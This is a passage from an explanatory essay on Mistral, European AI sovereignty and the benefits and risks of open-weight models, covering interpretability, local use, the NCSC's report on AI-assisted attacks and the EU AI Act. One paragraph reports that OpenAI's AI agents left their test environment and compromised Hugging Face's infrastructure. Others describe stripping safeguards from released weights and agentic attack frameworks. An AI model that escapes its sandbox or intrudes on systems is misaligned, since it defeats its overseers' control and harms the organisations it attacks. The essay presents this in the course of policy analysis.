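Even Mistral relies on American companies. Microsoft took a stake in it and began distributing Mistral Large in 2024, and the two expanded their partnership in 2026. Mistral also describes itself as an enthusiastic contributor to a coalition around Nemotron, the model family of the American chip designer Nvidia. Under Mensch's idea of sovereignty, this is acceptable as long as Mistral has something to offer in return, but it is far from controlling one's infrastructure.

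Openness also makes it easier for customers to leave Mistral. Suppose a company runs one of Mistral's open-weight models on servers in France. If Mistral doubles its support fees, the company can keep using the model and pay another firm for support, which is the freedom Lechelle wants customers to have. But it can also download a Chinese model and install it on the same servers. It will have to adjust its instructions and redo any training it added to the Mistral model, but it keeps its hardware, its data and most of its software. Because the company has its own copy of the weights, the Chinese developer can't switch the model off.

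Mistral announced that its platform would host other developers' open models, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, under the same regional controls as its own. Customers can keep their data in Europe, and Mistral still earns a fee. Yet Mensch had warned the inquiry that importing models means depending on choices made in the United States and China, and on the resulting biases, and hosting the models in France doesn't remove that dependence.

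Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, switched from Mistral to Chinese models in October 2026. Lechelle distinguishes between the resilience of a single organisation and the sovereignty of a country or continent. A switch like this can weaken Europe's sovereignty while leaving the organisation as resilient as before. Europe's model builders need customers who prefer to buy European, and an open licence gives customers no reason to do so.

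## Benefits and risks of releasing AI models

Lechelle also gives reasons for openness that have little to do with where a supplier is based. In 2024 he said that AI should be "a white box, not a black box", that people should use it on their own devices, and that "just a handful of companies" shouldn't concentrate the knowledge behind it. Each of these benefits requires a developer to release different things, and the weights alone are enough only for people to use AI on their own devices.

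### A white box

Lechelle has repeated the white-box claim in several forms. In October 2025 he told The Innovator that Probabl wanted to turn machine learning "from a black box" into something transparent and reliable. At the March 2026 hearing he said that regaining control of technology means being able to "ouvrir le capot, comprendre le moteur" (open the bonnet, understand the engine), according to the Assemblée nationale minutes. Publishing a model lets people inspect it, but whether they can understand how it works depends mostly on what kind of model it is.

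The fraud formula is easy to understand once it is visible. It gave the €900 payment, made at night from a new country, a 33% probability of fraud. To see how much the late hour mattered, an analyst can subtract its weight, 1.5, from z. That leaves z = −2.2 and a probability of 10%, so the same payment would have looked much less suspicious in the daytime. The analyst can do this because each weight except the starting value belongs to one named column, and the effects add up.

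The weights of an LLM have no such labels. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, each using the results of the one before. The effect of any one weight therefore depends on the text and on many other weights. Reading Mistral Large 3's 675 billion weights at one per second would take more than 21,000 years, and the reader still couldn't say why the model gave a particular answer.

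Access to the weights does help researchers. They can record what happens inside the model as it processes a sentence, change part of that process and see how the answer changes, whereas a paid service usually returns little more than text. But this work is slow, explains only some of a model's behaviour, and is very different from the analyst's subtraction. Basdevant and colleagues, whose framework Lechelle welcomed, note that access to source code helps people explain and reproduce what traditional software does. An AI system's behaviour, they add, also depends on its training data and hardware, and inspecting the finished system doesn't necessarily reveal their influence.

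People need the training data to find out what a model learned from. If a chatbot repeats a false claim about a medicine, someone with the dataset can search it for passages that make the claim. They would probably have to remove those passages and retrain the model to show that the passages caused the answer. Governments have moved towards asking for the data. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a forum post from EOLE, a European event on open source law, the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary in May 2026. Under this vocabulary, the developer of an "open source AI" model may withhold training data only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must then provide information about what is missing.

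Even a model that meets this standard, or Lechelle's own, wouldn't be a white box in the way the fraud formula is, because nobody designed the complicated part of an LLM by hand. Lechelle told the inquiry that technology "n'est pas si complexe" (isn't so complex) and that only its assembly is. That fits a cloud platform, which engineers put together from parts they understand, but it describes an LLM poorly.

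He also said in 2024, according to French Tech Journal, that nobody should need a doctorate to see what AI is useful for. This standard is much easier to meet, because people can learn what a tool is good for without knowing how it works. Many have already learned what AI is useful for by using closed chatbots.

### AI on people's own devices

Local use is the benefit that open-weight models deliver best, because it requires the weights, code to run them and a licence that allows the intended use, but not the training data. Lechelle's interest in local use goes back to Snips, whose voice software ran on the user's device. In 2026 he complained to the inquiry that selling everything "as a service" makes Europeans tenants of technology.

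Whether a model fits on a device depends mainly on its size. The memory needed for the weights is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

The French model Lucie has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format. Rounding them to 4 bits makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces its size to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Mistral Large 3 needs 1,350 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 340 at 4 bits, so "our own devices" would have to mean servers run by a company or other institution.

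Running the model locally keeps a user's questions private, but any private information that the model picked up in training stays in the weights.

Local use doesn't require a public release. Mensch told TIME in May 2024 that Mistral also installs its technology for customers who want full control, "and then we disappear from the loop". A bank can buy that arrangement under a private contract. Public release lets a school, a small company or anyone short of time run a model locally without negotiating.

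In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had to respond quickly after AI agents belonging to OpenAI left their test environment and compromised its infrastructure. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face couldn't work out the extent of the intrusion or contain it with closed American models, and used a Chinese open-weight model to help. This is one incident, and Columbia IGP has campaigned for openness since 2023, but the incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control.

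### Knowledge held by a handful of companies

Lechelle's worry about concentration was well founded in 2024. Mensch told TIME that Mistral had attracted about 15 people who knew how to train such models, perhaps 10% of all those who could at the time. That implies about 150 people worldwide, so "a handful" was hardly an exaggeration, although Mensch's estimate was a guess and the number has surely grown since.

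Releasing weights spreads the model but much less of the knowledge used to build it. Mensch said in the same interview that much of Mistral's intellectual property lay in how it selected and treated its data. He was defensive about it because, for a small company, "this is the only thing we have". An open-weight developer can therefore publish a model and withhold what a competitor would most like to learn. To spread the know-how, it would have to release the training code and data, along with documentation of what it tried and why. The strongest argument for Lechelle's strict definition, ahead of the white-box claim, is that other people can learn how to build a model from one they can rebuild.

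Basdevant and colleagues concede that openness "does not necessarily solve" the concentration of influence in well-funded laboratories, since even adapting a large model can take substantial investment in hardware. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) go further and argue that claims about "open" AI often divert attention from how concentrated the industry is.

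Releasing a model's weights spreads some power beyond its developer, because many companies can then host the model, compete on price and adapt it to languages or trades that the developer ignored. But these companies still depend on the developer to release the next version and set its terms. According to EOLE, Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through hosted services in April 2026, then released weights for a version of it in October under a licence with commercial restrictions. A company that had built its business on Meta's models had to wait six months for those weights and then check whether the licence covered it.

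### What a developer gives up

Lechelle's recorded concerns are dependence, opacity and concentration. Searches turned up no statement from him on the misuse of released models, on catastrophic risk or on how the EU's AI Act treats open models. This doesn't show whether he thinks the risks are large or small. In *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon describe a dispute between those who think the benefits of openness outweigh its risks and those who think open release endangers society more.

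The first risk is that a release is permanent. As Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) puts it, the technology becomes "detached from its provider" because anyone can download it. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can take down the page and publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies. The same permanence prevents a supplier from cutting off a French insurer that has downloaded the weights, so Europe can't have that protection without the risk. The problem is milder for ordinary open source software, because users of a library with a security hole want the corrected version, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

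Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. On a closed service, both run on the provider's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and weaken the trained refusals with further training. A hospital uses the same technique to teach a model its own vocabulary, so a developer can't easily prevent one use while allowing the other.

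The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with it. The provider of a closed model can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. The American developer Anthropic reports that in November 2025 it disrupted a cyber espionage campaign that was using its models. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have noticed. But Anthropic expects that judging how dangerous users are from their requests alone will become harder, and that the software users build around the model will matter more.

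Basdevant and colleagues reply that a model alone lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful, so safety has to come partly from the system around it. They are right about a hospital or a bank, which can add its own safeguards. The argument is much less reassuring when the user is an attacker, who builds the system and will leave the safeguards out.

A better defence of openness is to ask what a released model lets people do that they couldn't already do with closed models, search engines or existing software. Researchers call this the marginal risk. It is small for a model that only matches tools everyone has, and it grows with the model's abilities, so no single answer applies to all open models.

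### Attackers with cheap models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. Security testers originally built such tools to find weaknesses with the owner's permission. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illicitly sell access to closed models.

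Open models help attackers, but closing them all wouldn't have stopped these attacks. The NCSC named both routes but, according to Martin, didn't say how many attacks used each. It also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks are currently noisy and easy to detect.

This is only partly comforting, because many organisations don't follow good practice, and an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC was also describing the models attackers had in autumn 2026. A more capable open model could change that assessment, and nobody could take the model back after its release.

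Mensch had been far more confident two years earlier. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he told TIME in May 2024. He called a model a neutral tool and pointed out that nobody had banned the programming language C because people could write malware in it. He thought governments should control the quality of applications, not the underlying models. Asked whether Mistral might ever hold back a model because of what it could do, he answered, "Not in the foreseeable future."

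Mensch was speaking for himself and for a company whose business depended on releasing models, and nothing connects Lechelle with the claim. The claim was easier to defend in 2024, when models were much weaker. The comparison with C has since become poor, because a programming language doesn't search a network for weaknesses by itself. The NCSC's findings contradict "no risk" but fit Mensch's broader point that the same tool can be used for good and bad purposes.

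### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both applications and general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, and exempts open releases from some of the rules for each. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption for applications "surprisingly limited" because it doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses. For example, a company that uses an openly licensed system to sort job applicants still has to follow the high-risk rules.

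New duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with full or partial exemptions for openly licensed models, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). A developer that publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. It doesn't have to publish the data itself, so a model can fail Lechelle's rebuild test and still get the exemption.

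The relief ends for models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion fragments, would need:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23

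That is about an eightieth of the threshold, so a small, fully open model is well below it. The Act therefore places the most requirements on the largest models, which is sensible if the main worry is releasing a powerful model that nobody can recall. But the amount of computation is a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model trained with better methods could be more capable than an older one above the threshold.

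Lechelle's remarks on regulation at the March 2026 hearing were about laws other than the AI Act. He praised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for spreading a European value as far as California, but said that compliance took a small company almost as much effort as a giant, though he admitted he had no studies to support this. He also called regulation that protects European values indispensable and wanted it to go as far as requiring transparent algorithms, especially on social networks. One could use his remark about compliance to argue for exempting small developers of open models, and his remark about transparency to argue for stricter disclosure.
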